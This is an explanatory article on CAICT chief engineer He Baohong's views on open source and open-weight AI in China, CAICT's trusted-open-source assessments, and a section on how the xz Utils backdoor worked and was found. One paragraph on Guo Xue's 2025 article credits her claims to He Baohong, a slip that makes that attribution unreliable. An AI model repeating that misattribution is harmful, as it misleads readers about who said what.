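# He Baohong on open source and open-source AI models in China

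## Who He Baohong is and what open source means

He Baohong (何宝宏; He is the family name) is chief engineer of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 中国信息通信研究院), a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Before that he headed CAICT's Cloud Computing and Big Data Research Institute, whose work includes open source. Developers of open-source software publish its source code under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and redistribute it. CAICT writes standards for how Chinese companies handle such software and assesses projects and companies against them. It also organises OSCAR, an open-source industry conference, with China's communications standards association. In recent years the discussion of open source in China has widened from software to AI models that anyone can download.

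### Career

In August 2013 He Baohong was director of the Internet Center at the ministry's telecommunications institute, CAICT's predecessor. Alibaba Cloud's *He Baohong*, a machine-translated repost of a press interview about a big-data forum in Beijing, gives him that title and a doctorate. He told the reporter that big data had no clear definition and was not yet a separate industry because it still depended on cloud computing. He said cloud computing relates to big data roughly as an operating system relates to a database management system. The interview does not cover open source, but it shows why translated quotations need care. In the English text, he predicts that big data will need "at least 35 years" to separate from the cloud, and he places the cloud's infancy 35 years in the past, which would be 1978. The Chinese original very probably had "three to five years".

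He went on to lead the Cloud Computing and Big Data Research Institute, which Chinese reports shorten to 云大所. His years there are hard to date, and much of the institute's open-source work is credited to other people. *Wei Li*, a speaker biography from the telecoms trade show MWC Shanghai, lists Li Wei, a deputy director of the institute, as responsible for open source, cloud computing and digital transformation. Li also chairs the standards association's committee on cloud computing standards and open-source promotion, and has written more than 50 industry and international standards. He Baohong was responsible for this work as head of the institute, but that does not mean he did it himself.

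He was chief engineer of the whole academy by 12 September 2026, though he may have taken up the post well before then. Securities Times's *中国信通院总工程师何宝宏：构建差异化算力布局体系*, published that day, gives him the title in its report of his speech at a national conference on computing power. He spoke about where China should build data centres. He said regions that already have many should upgrade them and fill gaps in urgent demand, while regions rich in resources should take on work that can wait, such as training models and storing rarely used data.

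Yu Xiaohui was an earlier chief engineer of the academy, then called CATR, according to *YU Xiaohui*, a biography from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. Yu was later listed with a CAICT affiliation as second author of Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), *我国新一代信息技术产业发展回顾与展望*, a review of ten years of China's information technology industry. In September 2026 a vice-minister of industry with the same name, in the same characters, spoke at the opening of a communications exhibition in Beijing, according to the Xinhua reporter Zhou (2026), in *工业和信息化部：加快信息通信网络和行业智能化升级*. They are very likely the same man, in which case an earlier holder of He Baohong's current post went on to become a vice-minister.

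### What CAICT does and why its officials' words matter

CAICT dates from 1957. In an April 2020 handbook, *新基建产品手册* ("New infrastructure product manual"), it described itself as a research institution directly under the ministry that supports the ministry on strategy, planning, policy, standards, and testing and certification. In 2021, Guo Xue, then deputy director of the cloud institute's cloud computing department, told Zhu in *Interview with Guo Xue, Institute of Cloud Technology, Information and Communication Institute* that her own work consisted of researching the industry, supporting government policy documents, drafting standards, testing against them, and bringing companies together on common platforms.

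CAICT therefore does several jobs that separate bodies often do elsewhere. Guo gave the example of a standard for open-source governance, which means the rules and procedures an organisation uses to choose, check, update and contribute to open-source software. CAICT's staff developed a general method from the practice of managing such software, and companies use it internally to limit their risks. The academy also tests for compliance with its standards, and it releases new standards and white papers at the OSCAR conference, which was held for the fifth time in 2021. It sells no software, and Guo called it a neutral third party. However, it has a stake in its framework because it wrote the criteria it uses to judge others.

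CAICT's staff also work close to policymaking. ITU's *Xin Yongfei* describes a CAICT policy researcher who carried out projects for the industry ministry and the national planning commission and helped develop Made in China 2025, the government's manufacturing strategy. State media also repeat the academy's figures. In December 2025 Wei Kai, who heads CAICT's separate institute for AI, put the core of China's AI industry at more than 900 billion yuan in 2024 and forecast more than 1.2 trillion for 2025. State television carried the estimate, as did the *网信产业动态周报* (2025), a weekly industry news digest from the National Engineering Research Center for Industrial Control System Information Security.

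A CAICT official's speech does not have the force of law, and an industry standard binds a company only where a regulator, a contract or a customer requires it. Government policy on open source comes from higher up. The 14th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2021, was the first such plan to mention open source. The plan promised support for open-source communities and a better legal framework for intellectual property, and encouraged companies to open their source code, according to Lu (2024) in *开源推动人工智能高速发展*. In June 2026 a vice-minister, Xiong Jijun, announced the ministry's next steps, including more open-source work on basic software, industrial software and AI, and better rules for open-source security, according to Zhou's (2026) Xinhua report, *我国将加快推进开源体系建设* ("China will speed up the building of its open-source system").

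A speech by a CAICT official can offer an early view of how people who advise the ministry and draft the standards frame a problem. A company that expects to undergo one of CAICT's "trusted open source" assessments has a practical reason to follow these speeches.

### Licences, communities and foundations

In *开源芯片生态技术体系构建面临的机遇与挑战*, a paper on open-source chips, Bao and Sun (2022) explain that open source lets anyone obtain, study, modify and pass on source code within the limits set by copyright. They also cite a 2019 survey in which 99% of software contained open-source components. Long, Wang and colleagues extend the idea to design documents and other creative work, again with a licence that sets the copyright terms, in *国际开源发展经验及其对我国开源创新体系建设的启示*, a paper on what China can learn from open source abroad.

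Software needs a licence to be open source because copyright, by default, reserves copying and modification to the author. Code that a programmer posts on a website without a licence is therefore not open source, even though people can read it. A licence gives everyone who receives the code standing permission to copy and modify it, subject to conditions. The Open Source Initiative, an American non-profit, maintains a widely used definition of open source and reviews licences against it. China has its own licences, the Mulan family. Zhou reported that in June 2026 their stewards donated six of them, each for a different situation, to a Chinese foundation.

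Open-source licences differ mainly in what they require of someone who changes the code and passes it on. A permissive licence requires very little. The MIT licence, for example, lets a company build the code into a closed commercial product as long as it keeps the copyright notice and the licence text. A copyleft licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it open. The best-known example is the GNU General Public License, which covers the Linux kernel. A phone maker that ships handsets with a modified kernel must offer the kernel's source code to the people who receive them. The apps on the phone can stay closed because they run on the kernel without being part of it. A company that modifies the kernel only for its own servers does not have to share the source, because the requirement applies only to distributed versions. In a large organisation with thousands of components,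 working out which conditions apply to each one is a routine part of open-source governance.

A project community is the people and companies who write, test, document and maintain a piece of open-source work and decide which changes to accept. In June 2026, for example, a new community formed around LoongArch, a Chinese instruction set (the list of basic commands a processor can carry out). If a project has a licence but no community, the code stays legally open, but nobody maintains it for the people who depend on it.

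A foundation is a legal body that can hold a project's trademarks, money and other assets, so that no single company controls them. China's main example is the OpenAtom Foundation, which Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and several other companies set up in June 2020. In 2024 Lu listed the operating system Anolis as Alibaba's platform, and in June 2026 it was one of seven projects whose backers signed donation agreements with OpenAtom. Even after a project is donated, a company that employs most of its programmers can still steer it.

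### How an open-weight model differs from open-source software

People write the source code of ordinary software, and anyone who has it can read how the program works, change a line and rebuild the whole. To make a large language model, developers write a fairly small amount of code and run it over an enormous body of text, which produces billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the model responds. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its developer also publishes the training data and code. People who download it can run it on their own machines and train it further for a particular task. They cannot read the weights as a programmer reads source code, and without the training data and code they cannot check what the model learned from or build it again from the start. Some developers release weights under the same permissive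 terms as software, while others limit who may use them and for what. Chinese writers commonly use one word, 开源 (open source), for software and for models released in any of these ways. For instance, Long, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *关于构建我国人工智能开源创新生态体系的建议*, describe DeepSeek's models as open-source large language models. A Chinese official who praises open-source models may therefore mean only that the weights are available.

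### The record of his views

Searches found no signed article or book by He Baohong on open source, and no full-length interview with him on the subject. Search engines cover Chinese sites unevenly, so this is weak evidence that none exists. The available sources are mostly other people's reports of his talks, including accounts of a 2022 keynote on open source as a digital public good.

A conference report can establish when he spoke, under what title and on what subject, but it is less reliable for his reasoning. The report on his September 2026 speech, for example, reduces it to one paragraph, and the reporter chose what to keep. A direct quotation is stronger evidence than a paraphrase, and two independent reports that agree are stronger evidence than either alone. However, many Chinese outlets reprint the same press release, and those copies count as only one source.

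White papers are longer and more careful, but they record an institution's position. CAICT's paper on open-source governance, Li, Guo and colleagues (2018), *开源治理白皮书*, lists 22 writers, and He is not one of them. Fourteen companies and institutes took part, including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba Cloud, IBM and Red Hat, so the text also reflects what suppliers of open-source software were willing to endorse. CAICT's *开源产业白皮书* ("Open-source industry white paper") draws on 4,135 valid questionnaires and on scans of program code. Its preface says open source breaks down technical barriers, and warns of risks in intellectual property, security and maintenance. He may well agree, but nothing in the preface connects these views to him.

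He Baohong's colleagues have published under their own names, and their views are the ones most easily mistaken for his. In her 2021 interview, Guo Xue advised companies to decide what they want from open source before opening their code, and said there is no shame in making money. Guo (2025), in *全球开源生态发展现状、趋势与对策建议*, describes open source as a new mode of production and recommends closer international cooperation. These views are Guo's, and CAICT's statements about AI models need equally careful attribution because they may come from Wei Kai's institute, which He Baohong did not run. Foreign surveys are more useful for background than for information about him. *Open Source Software Country Intelligence Report* (Thévenet, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2023), prepared for a European Commission programme, relies on desk research in public sources and describes China's open-source scene as of July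 2023.

A remark can be attributed to He only if the source names him, because the title "chief engineer" could refer to someone else. The date of He's appointment is uncertain, so a 2025 report that cites "CAICT's chief engineer" without a name may refer to his predecessor. The ministry also has its own chief engineer, Zhong Zhihong, who spoke at the same computing conference as He on the same day in September 2026.

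## Open source as a digital public good

He Baohong's fullest known statement on open source is "From Open Source to Digital Public Goods", a keynote he gave at the OSCAR conference in Beijing on 16 September 2022. He was then director of the Cloud Computing and Big Data Research Institute. Searches found only one account of the keynote, a machine-translated English paragraph in a conference report on SegmentFault, a Chinese website for programmers that helped organise the event. They found no transcript or Chinese version.

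### The 2022 keynote

According to that paragraph, He Baohong said the "main contradiction" of open source had moved from production to use. The phrase is very probably 主要矛盾, a stock term of Chinese Marxism for the problem that matters most at a given stage. He said cloud computing and AI had made the industry rethink how it builds open-source systems and how it opens them, and that open source also had to work more closely with laws, regulations and standards.

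He then said that open source and Web3 had begun to influence each other in community building, licence revision and technology for establishing trust. Web3 is a loose name for internet services that run on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single organisation keeps. His last reported point was that open source had become a typical way of producing and supplying digital public goods. The paragraph reporting these remarks gives no examples or reasons.

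### The policy setting

The keynote came in the second year of the 14th Five-Year Plan (2021–2025). The plan covers open source in its section on developing and applying key digital technologies, as the Shanghai Open Source Information Technology Association notes. The passage, which Lu quotes in full, classifies open-source communities as "innovation consortia" and encourages companies to open hardware designs and application services as well as source code. It does not mention public goods. The planners treated open source mainly as a means of developing technology, while He Baohong's title presented it as a public good.

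The government was interested in open source before the plan. Guo Xue, He's colleague at the institute, told Zhu that the national planning commission had mentioned open-source development teams in connection with a 2016 plan for information technology. A 2020 policy from the commission and the internet regulator also supported open-source communities. At the 2022 conference, Dai Xiaohui, secretary-general of the communications standards association, said national attention had grown since the 14th plan and that open source could not develop healthily without standards. He Baohong, whom the association was hosting, likewise called for closer work with standards.

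### Two tests for a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use does not reduce what is left for others and if nobody can be shut out. Street lighting is a common example. A subscription television channel meets only the first condition, because one more viewer takes nothing from the rest but the company can cut off anyone who does not pay.

An open-source code library, a package of ready-made functions that other programs use, meets both conditions. A bank in Shanghai can download a library without leaving any less of it for a hospital in Nairobi, and the licence permits both to use it. The owner can change the terms for later versions but cannot recall copies already published. In March 2024 the company behind Redis, a widely used database, put its new releases under more restrictive licences. Other programmers continued developing the last open version as Valkey.

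Whether code meets the second test of a public good, that nobody can be excluded from using it, depends on its licence. Tong (2026) warns in *China is rewriting the rules of open-source software* that Chinese licences carry conditions Western users may not expect. A licence can require users to keep a copyright notice without excluding anyone, but if it limits who may use the code, or for what purpose, the code fails the test and is also not open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition.

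A maintainer's time is an ordinary private good. If she spends an hour on one company's bug report, another company does not get that hour, and she can refuse a request or charge for it.

A hosting platform, where programmers store and exchange code, is closer to the television channel. One more download costs very little unless the servers are overloaded, but the operator can close accounts and hide projects. In July 2019 GitHub, the largest platform, restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with American sanctions. In May 2022 its Chinese counterpart, Gitee, hid many public projects until its staff reviewed them. People who already had copies of the code could keep using them.

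The United Nations uses the term differently. Guo's 2025 article traces the now common definition to Secretary-General António Guterres, who in 2020 built on work by the American economist Shane Greenstein. The definition covers open-source software, open data, open AI models, open standards and open content that respect privacy and applicable laws and do no harm. An economist would count spyware under an open licence as a public good, but the UN would not. SegmentFault's paragraph does not make clear which sense He Baohong meant, though "production and supply" is closer to the language of economics.

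### The argument, step by step

The reported remarks are separate assertions. One way to connect them is the following, in which steps 3 and 5 and the links between the steps are reconstruction:

1. The main problem of open source has moved from producing it to using it. (Reported)
2. Cloud computing and AI have changed how the industry builds and opens systems. (Reported)
3. Many organisations now depend on the same code, which all of them can use and none can withhold from the others. (Reconstruction)
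4. Open source has therefore become a typical way of producing and supplying digital public goods. (Reported, without the "therefore")
5. Buying and selling alone will not keep such a good maintained, safe and lawful to use. (Reconstruction)
6. Open source must therefore work more closely with law, regulation and standards. (Reported, again without the "therefore")

SegmentFault puts the remark about public goods last, so He Baohong may instead have meant it as the conclusion and the remark about law and standards as a step towards it.

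On either reading, he called open source a way of producing public goods, and the inputs to a public good need not be public goods themselves. Every passing ship can use the light from a lighthouse, but someone has to pay the keeper. The difficulty for his argument is that open-source projects need scarce, private labour to make something they cannot charge people to copy.

### Production or use

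CAICT's announcement of the 2022 conference, which SegmentFault also carried, fits his claim that use had become the main problem. Three of the four questions it listed were about users: how to judge a company's open-source governance, how to keep applications secure, and what a company's open-source office should do. New code is not scarce. China had 4.25 million active open-source projects in 2025, about 41% more than a year earlier, according to an OpenAtom Foundation count that Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cite in *开源，如何站上AI时代的C位？* ("How does open source take centre stage in the AI era?").

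A count of projects shows little about their quality or how long they will last. More than 20 specialists met under the China Computer Federation to discuss the field's difficulties. *开源生态的挑战* ("Challenges of the open-source ecosystem"; Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2024), their report, calls a sustainable ecosystem an unsolved problem. According to Guo, China has less than 10% of the world's open-source operating-system projects, but half of those for front-end software, the part of a website or app that users see. Zhou reported that in June 2026 Vice-Minister Xiong Jijun still listed supply first and adoption second among the next steps. He Baohong's claim is more convincing for open source worldwide than for the basic software that the ministry wants Chinese developers to produce.

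His point about cloud computing is easier to support. A cloud company can modify a copyleft program, rent out access to it and keep the changes private, because most copyleft licences do not count this as distribution. Redis changed its licences because cloud companies were selling its database as a service. He may have had such cases in mind when he spoke of new ways of opening software, but he names none in the paragraph.

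### Who pays for maintenance

ethpanda's *Vitalik:我们应该少谈公共物品资助,多谈开源资助*, a Chinese translation of an essay by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, gives the standard explanation of why public goods are underfunded. If a project gives a million people a small benefit each, probably none of them will find it worth funding, even if the total benefit is large. Suppose a software library costs 500,000 yuan a year to maintain and each of a million users gains 10 yuan from it. The total gain is 10 million yuan, twenty times the cost, but no single user has a reason to pay for it, and each can wait for someone else to do so.

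Eghbal's *Roads and Bridges* (2016) describes the largely unseen labour behind such code. One of her cases is OpenSSL, which encrypted traffic for about two-thirds of websites when researchers found a serious flaw in it in 2014. The project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. Large technology companies began to fund it only after the flaw put their customers at risk.

Some users gain enough from open source to pay for it without such a shock. Guo reports that openEuler, an operating system that Huawei started, has 26 core donors and 20,000 developers. She also cites a European Commission study in which about €1 billion invested in open-source software in 2018 had an economic impact of €65–95 billion. That figure is a good argument for public funding, but it gives little reason to expect private funding because most of the benefit went to people and companies that had not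 paid.

Governments can also fund open source, or release code they have already paid for. Guo cites a US policy of August 2016 that required federal agencies to publish at least 20% of their newly developed code as open source. In China, *关于健全数字公共产品制度推进开源创新生态建设的若干思考* (2024), an article on institutions for digital public goods, finds that the country has too few laws on them and weak arrangements for managing them, and recommends that companies give something back to the projects they use. In 2026, Xiong proposed new business models to turn community code into products. According to *OSS Commercialization*, a chapter of a Chinese open-source annual report, making money is essential to keeping projects going but is one of the hardest tasks for open-source companies.

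Web3 offers another possible source of funding, which may be why it came up in the keynote. *Fostering a Digital Commons*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes open-source infrastructure as consistently underfunded and discusses blockchain experiments meant to increase its quantity and quality. Argast (2023), in *Cyber-visions of altruism*, finds "public goods" hard to define in Web3 circles, and Buterin complains that commercial projects with their own tokens use the label. He prefers to talk about funding open source, partly because many people take "public good" to mean something the government makes. The same misunderstanding is likely in Chinese, where officials often use 公共产品 for things the state provides.

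### Standards and volunteers

Whether standards help maintainers depends on who has to do the work. CAICT's standard for open-source governance applies to companies that use the software, so those companies both do the checking and benefit from it. In May 2022 CAICT also released a standard for project communities, covering their governance, operation, development and infrastructure. Maintainers have to do the work of meeting this standard, while much of the benefit goes to cautious adopters such as banks. According to SegmentFault's report of the launch, CAICT justified the standard on the grounds that Chinese projects lagged far behind well-known international ones in how they ran their communities.

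The seven communities in the first round of grading included openEuler, the database OceanBase and the messaging system RocketMQ. All seven grew out of large companies, four from Huawei and one each from Tencent, Ant Group and Alibaba. These companies have paid staff who can prepare for an assessment, so the results don't show how a volunteer with a few free evenings a week would cope. A bank could pay that volunteer to meet the standard, but users of free code have little reason to fund its maintenance.

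Open-source projects can also set standards without a committee. Guo points out that Linux runs 99% of the world's supercomputers and that nearly 96% of organisations in cloud computing have adopted Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many servers. Companies make their products compatible with such projects because everyone else does. In these fields, a standards body that works with open source, as He Baohong recommended, may mostly record what programmers have already decided.

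### Public goods and national strategy

The two economic tests do not depend on the producer's motives. The United States built the satellite navigation system GPS for its armed forces, and anyone in the world can use the signal. A Chinese project that the state supports for strategic reasons can also be a public good.

China's strategic reasons for supporting open source are public. Long, Wang and colleagues call open source an important route to China's self-reliance in science and technology. *Open code, closed system* (2025), from the Warsaw research centre OSW, describes it as part of China's effort to build a technological ecosystem that can withstand American sanctions. In June 2026 the OpenAtom Foundation's deputy secretary-general, Li Bo, spoke of using an open base to break technological monopolies, according to CCTV's *我国开源生态版图持续扩容* (2026). People's Daily's *China committed to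 open-source development for greater innovation, shared gains* (2026) presents the same policy as a benefit to other countries.

These aims are compatible as long as the strategy does not require keeping anyone out. Open code is useful against sanctions because nobody can recall a published copy, but for the same reason China cannot withhold its own open code from a rival. The aims are more likely to conflict over maintainers and platforms. In October 2024 the maintainers of the Linux kernel removed about a dozen Russian programmers from the official list of maintainers because of sanctions, though Russians could still download the kernel. A government that fears similar treatment has good reason to want communities and hosting platforms at home, and it could then shut others out of them.

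Searches found no other dated statement by He Baohong on open source as strategy or infrastructure. In his September 2026 speech on computing power, he recommended building the full chain of chips, servers, databases and models, and letting real business demand drive construction. The emphasis on demand resembles his 2022 point about use, but the Securities Times report of the speech does not mention open source.

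### Guo Xue's 2025 article

Guo's article comes closest to a full version of the public-goods argument from inside CAICT. She published it two and a half years after He Baohong's keynote, when she headed the open-source and software security department of the institute he had led.

He Baohong says open source has three features: openness, a public character and collaboration. Under public character, she says that one person's use does not affect another's, and that this satisfies the basic character of a public good. This is the first economic test of a public good, non-rivalry. The second, non-excludability, appears under openness, where she says anyone has the right to obtain and use the work. She does not apply either test to maintainers' time or to platforms.

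Much of the article is about the value of open source. Guo argues that shared development lowers the cost of innovation, connects industries, adds to economic output and helps with social problems. One of her examples is Google's Open Health Stack, open-source software that developers used to build a maternal health app in Kenya. She also reports that 45% of the 100 most active projects worldwide in 2023 came from the United States, 17% from China and 15% from the European Union.

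Guo's remedies mainly concern who should run the projects, whereas He, according to the report of his keynote, called for closer work with law and standards. She wants foundations to coordinate projects in key fields, alliances to support small but promising ones, and industry associations to look after those specific to a trade. She thinks companies should set up open-source offices to choose internal projects and prepare them for release. She also recommends that projects recruit developers from more countries to depend less on any one region.

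## How CAICT assesses open-source software and its risks

He Baohong's institute ran CAICT's "trusted open source" (可信开源) programme of standards and assessments for open-source projects, communities, suppliers and users. The programme serves organisations such as banks and car makers, which depend on code that outsiders wrote and need to know whether they can use it lawfully and safely. CAICT announced new results from the programme at the September 2022 conference where He gave his keynote on digital public goods.

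### What "trusted" means

Since 2018, CAICT has treated trustworthiness as the sum of openness, transparency, compliance and security, according to SegmentFault. Software can therefore meet some of these criteria and fail others, as when a program has no known security flaws but its supplier ignores a licence.

None of the four terms refers to where the software was made. A Chinese company can mislead its users about what its software contains. In 2019 CAICT and seven banks and insurers wrote *金融行业开源治理白皮书* ("White paper on open-source governance in the financial industry"), which includes the case of a Chinese browser. Its maker had advertised it as entirely its own work, but in 2018 testers found the engine of Google's Chrome inside.

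When Chinese officials and companies say they want home-grown technology, they usually use another phrase, 自主可控 ("self-reliant and controllable"). In September 2025 the China Software Industry Association published a standard for "controllable open source" (可控开源) in operating-system communities. CAICT's assessments overlap with this idea, because they also check how far a company controls the intellectual property in its software. In 2021 the central bank and four other authorities told financial institutions to use open source in an orderly way and to increase their self-reliance and control, according to a 2023 notice from the Jiangsu Digital Finance Association.

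### From a cloud alliance to a demonstration community

The programme grew out of CAICT's work on cloud computing. SegmentFault dates the academy's first open-source alliance to 2015, whereas Li, Guo and colleagues give February 2016 in their 2018 white paper. Both dates may be right, since SegmentFault's report, read in machine translation, seems to mean that CAICT began preparing the alliance in 2015. By early 2018 the alliance had about 50 member companies. Nineteen suppliers of OpenStack, an open-source system for running a cloud, had passed its tests, as had five suppliers of containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run.

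From 2018 CAICT also set up communities for industries that mainly use open source: finance, communications, technology manufacturing and, in 2022, cars. Members exchange experience and agree on rules, but do not necessarily write code together. The finance community began with more than ten financial institutions and several technology companies, including Huawei and Tencent. It had working groups on governance, choosing software and starting new projects. CAICT added a programme on licence compliance and a "trusted open-source community group" for project communities.

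In September 2022, CAICT announced the Open Source Supply Chain Security Demonstration Community. A software supply chain is all the outside components, tools and maintainers that a piece of software depends on. The first four members were one software seller, Baolande Software, and three companies that mainly use software: Changan Automobile, Shanghai Pudong Development Bank and Haitong Securities.

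He Baohong's colleagues presented this work at the 2022 conference, where Li Wei introduced a research report on open source worldwide and Guo Xue gave the overview of trusted open source. Searches found no remark by He Baohong on the assessments. At the 2025 conference, CAICT's chief engineer named standards as one of three trends in open source, alongside better supply and wider use in traditional industries, according to Aikesheng Open Source Community's *How China’s 2025 OSCAR Conference Is Driving Trusted AI and Open‑Source Standards*. That account does not name the chief engineer, who may not have been He Baohong.

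### The risks in CAICT's white papers

In 2018 Li, Guo and colleagues listed five risks: security and four legal ones. The legal risks were that a company might breach a licence, infringe someone's intellectual property, combine code under incompatible licences or have to publish its own code. CAICT's 2019 white paper merged these four into one category (intellectual property and compliance), kept security, and added technical operation.

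Intellectual property risks involve patents as well as copyleft. The MIT and BSD licences, for example, do not explicitly grant permission to use the authors' patents. The security category includes both accidental flaws and malicious code. Most licences disclaim liability, so a company can seldom recover its losses from the programmers. Technical operation is the burden of running software without a vendor. A bank that buys a closed product can call the supplier when the product fails, but with a free project its own staff must find the fault and keep up with frequent new versions.

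CAICT measured these risks with code scans and 4,135 questionnaires, collected by telephone and online. Of the companies that replied, 86.7% already used open source and another 10.6% planned to. Among the 550 that did not yet use it, 43.4% lacked a suitable product, 35.2% worried about security and only 9.8% said they could not meet compliance requirements. The last figure may mean that licences rarely caused problems, or that few companies had checked them.

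CAICT scanned about 20 popular programs and components. If more than five files in a program matched a known component, CAICT recorded the program as possibly containing it. CAICT then looked up the component's licence and known vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. In Kubernetes, it found three components under the GNU General Public License and no vulnerabilities. In Ansible, a tool for configuring servers, it found 33 vulnerabilities, three of them critical.

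CAICT warned that its component library was incomplete and that matches could be wrong. A wrong match may have affected the results for Spring Cloud, a set of tools for Java programmers. All eight vulnerabilities that CAICT listed for it are flaws in Git, a separate program for tracking changes to code, which the scanner had counted as a component of Spring Cloud. If that match was wrong, all eight findings were wrong too.

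CAICT ran three commercial scanners on the same software for *开源生态白皮书* ("Open-source ecosystem white paper"), published in October 2020, and printed the results without correcting them. The table shows how many vulnerabilities each scanner reported, with the number rated high or critical in brackets.

| Software | Scanner A | Scanner B | Scanner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubbo | 116 (66) | 480 (7) | 176 (106) |
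| Kubernetes | 21 (12) | 81 (0) | 29 (11) |
| Mesos | 21 (10) | 66 (1) | 115 (58) |
| TensorFlow | 140 (67) | 239 (12) | 71 (25) |

A bank that refused all software with serious flaws would accept Kubernetes on scanner B's results and reject it on the other two. The scanners' licence results also differed. In Dubbo, which connects parts of large applications, they found 1, 42 and 43 copyleft components. CAICT explained that the tools define components differently and vary in how well they trace a program's dependencies. None of the three found any vulnerability in Ansible, which had 33 in the 2019 scan. Engineers can use such counts to decide where to look, but the counts are a poor basis for accepting or rejecting software.

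CAICT did not scan for operational risk, which depends on the user's staff as much as on the code. In the 2020 survey, 63.4% of user companies said they had too many open-source packages to manage easily, while 50.2% named security flaws. At 55.1% of companies, each technical team managed its own open-source software without central control. These answers support He Baohong's later claim that using open-source software had become the main problem.

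### Losing access to foreign software

Neither the 2019 nor the 2020 list has a separate category for losing access to a foreign project or platform. The white paper for banks comes closest in its discussion of uncertainty in the "upstream supply chain". Its main examples are commercial decisions from 2018, when the companies behind Redis, MongoDB and parts of Kafka put some of their software under more restrictive licences, and Oracle announced that it would stop free public updates of Java SE 8 for business users. CAICT and the banks also warned that the law of the country where a foundation is registered could restrict future use of its software.

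That country is usually the United States. In 2020 CAICT listed four foundations for telecoms software, all registered there. In the same survey, 46.1% of Chinese companies that published their own projects chose GitHub as the host, and 32.8% chose Gitee.

The 2020 white paper also describes how ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, handled American export rules. In 2018 the US government barred American companies from supplying ZTE for about three months, which stopped much of its business. Published open-source code is generally outside the rules, but some American encryption software is covered until someone notifies the Commerce Department. ZTE therefore checked each new version that entered its internal library and filed a notification if the code might be American and might contain encryption.

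This procedure keeps a company within the current rules, but it cannot stop a government from changing them or a platform from closing an account. With an internal copy of the code, ZTE would keep what it already had but could still lose access to later fixes. Assessing a single company can do little about these dangers.

### How an assessment works

An organisation first chooses what it wants CAICT to assess. A bank can apply for a review of its open-source governance, a supplier can submit a product, and a project can submit its community.

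The white paper for banks lists nine areas that governance should cover: organisation, internal rules, choice of software, conditions of use, risk management, modification, continuous tracking, contributions to projects, and withdrawal of old software. A company needs someone responsible for each area and records of what was done. Pudong Development Bank, for example, permits open-source software only from its internal store. By 2019 it had approved 451 versions of open-source programs and placed 151 of them in the store.

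The companies in the demonstration community went through a test of their software's code. SegmentFault reports that they improved in four respects, which CAICT's white papers help to explain:

- **Code origin:** where each component came from, with its author, version and licence.
- **Code quality:** whether the code contains known vulnerabilities or other defects.
- **Control of intellectual property:** whether the company has the rights it needs and meets the conditions of every licence.
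- **Product maturity:** whether the software performs well, has proper documentation and support, and already works for real users.

The word "improved" suggests that companies could correct problems during the process. CAICT announces the results at the OSCAR conference. Companies that pass the governance assessment receive a certificate from the communications standards association, and Pudong Development Bank was among the first financial institutions to get one. The companies that completed the code test became the first members of the demonstration community. Searches found no public pass mark, fee or expiry date.

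### An invented example

In an invented example, a bank wants to buy a message queue, which is middleware that passes data between programs. The supplier describes the product as its own work and lists 60 open-source components.

The bank's scanner finds 63 components, three more than the supplier listed. One of the three matches only six files, just above CAICT's threshold, and an engineer finds that those files are standard licence texts. The other two are really in the software. The supplier forgot one and did not know about the other, which a subcontractor had added. The bank now has a correct list of 62 components.

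One of the missing components is a compression library under the GNU General Public License. The supplier has built it into the product it distributes to customers, so it must offer them the source code of the combined program or remove the library. The supplier decides to replace the library. If the bank had added the library itself, it would have had this obligation only for software it distributes, such as its mobile app.

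The scanner also reports nine serious vulnerabilities. Six are in testing tools that the supplier does not ship, and the supplier fixes the other three. Two other banks have used the product for a year, but its development depends on two programmers. The bank accepts the product on conditions. It will use the product first in its meeting-room booking system, keep an alternative ready and wait until later to use it for payments. China CITIC Bank describes a similar approach in the white paper for banks, testing software in less important systems before using it more widely.

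In this example, the scan was the quickest step. The decision depended on people who could tell a real component from a false match and who knew how the bank would use the product.

### The xz Utils backdoor

A 2024 case exposed a weakness in this kind of checking. XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools that most Linux systems include. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work of maintaining them. From late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent useful improvements, gained his trust and became a co-maintainer. In February and March 2024 Jia Tan published two versions with a backdoor, a hidden way into a system. On some Linux systems it would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through the program that administrators use to log in remotely.

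Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the problem to the backdoor and published a warning on 29 March. By then the backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux, and few companies were running it on important systems.

XZ Utils would probably have passed the four checks before that date. The code came from the project's official releases, no database listed the flaw, the licences were in order, and the software had been in use around the world for more than a decade. An official maintainer had planted the backdoor, so getting the software from an official site gave no protection against it. Pudong Development Bank had stated in 2019 that taking software from official or approved sites ensured that it contained no planted backdoor. Jia Tan's arrival might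 even have counted as an improvement under the measures of project health that Li, Guo and colleagues recommended, such as the number and growth of contributors. Their white paper is also inconsistent, stating in one place that open-source products generally contain no malicious backdoors and in another that backdoors do occur.

Some checks could have helped. Jia Tan put a crucial part of the attack in the release files but not in the project's public code history, so comparing the two would have shown a difference. Li, Guo and colleagues also advised companies to test software under heavy load and watch its processor use, which is close to how Freund found the problem. CITIC Bank's preference for mature versions would have offered some protection by delaying its adoption of new releases.

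Good governance helped more after the warning. A company with an accurate list of its components could search for the two versions and remove them the same day, while one without a list had to inspect every system. In 2025 the news site Cybernews reported that dozens of Linux images on Docker Hub, a public store of ready-to-run software, still contained the backdoor. *产业研发视角下的开源软件供应链攻击问题研究* (Hu et al., 2026), a study of supply-chain attacks from the viewpoint of industry, cites that report.

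None of the four checks addresses the conditions that let Jia Tan in. Collin was overworked and unpaid, and a stranger offered help. Money or staff from the companies that relied on his code might have helped more than another test of the code.

### One body in several roles

Because CAICT also convenes the companies it assesses, it may hesitate to fail a member, and members may shape the rules to suit their own practices.

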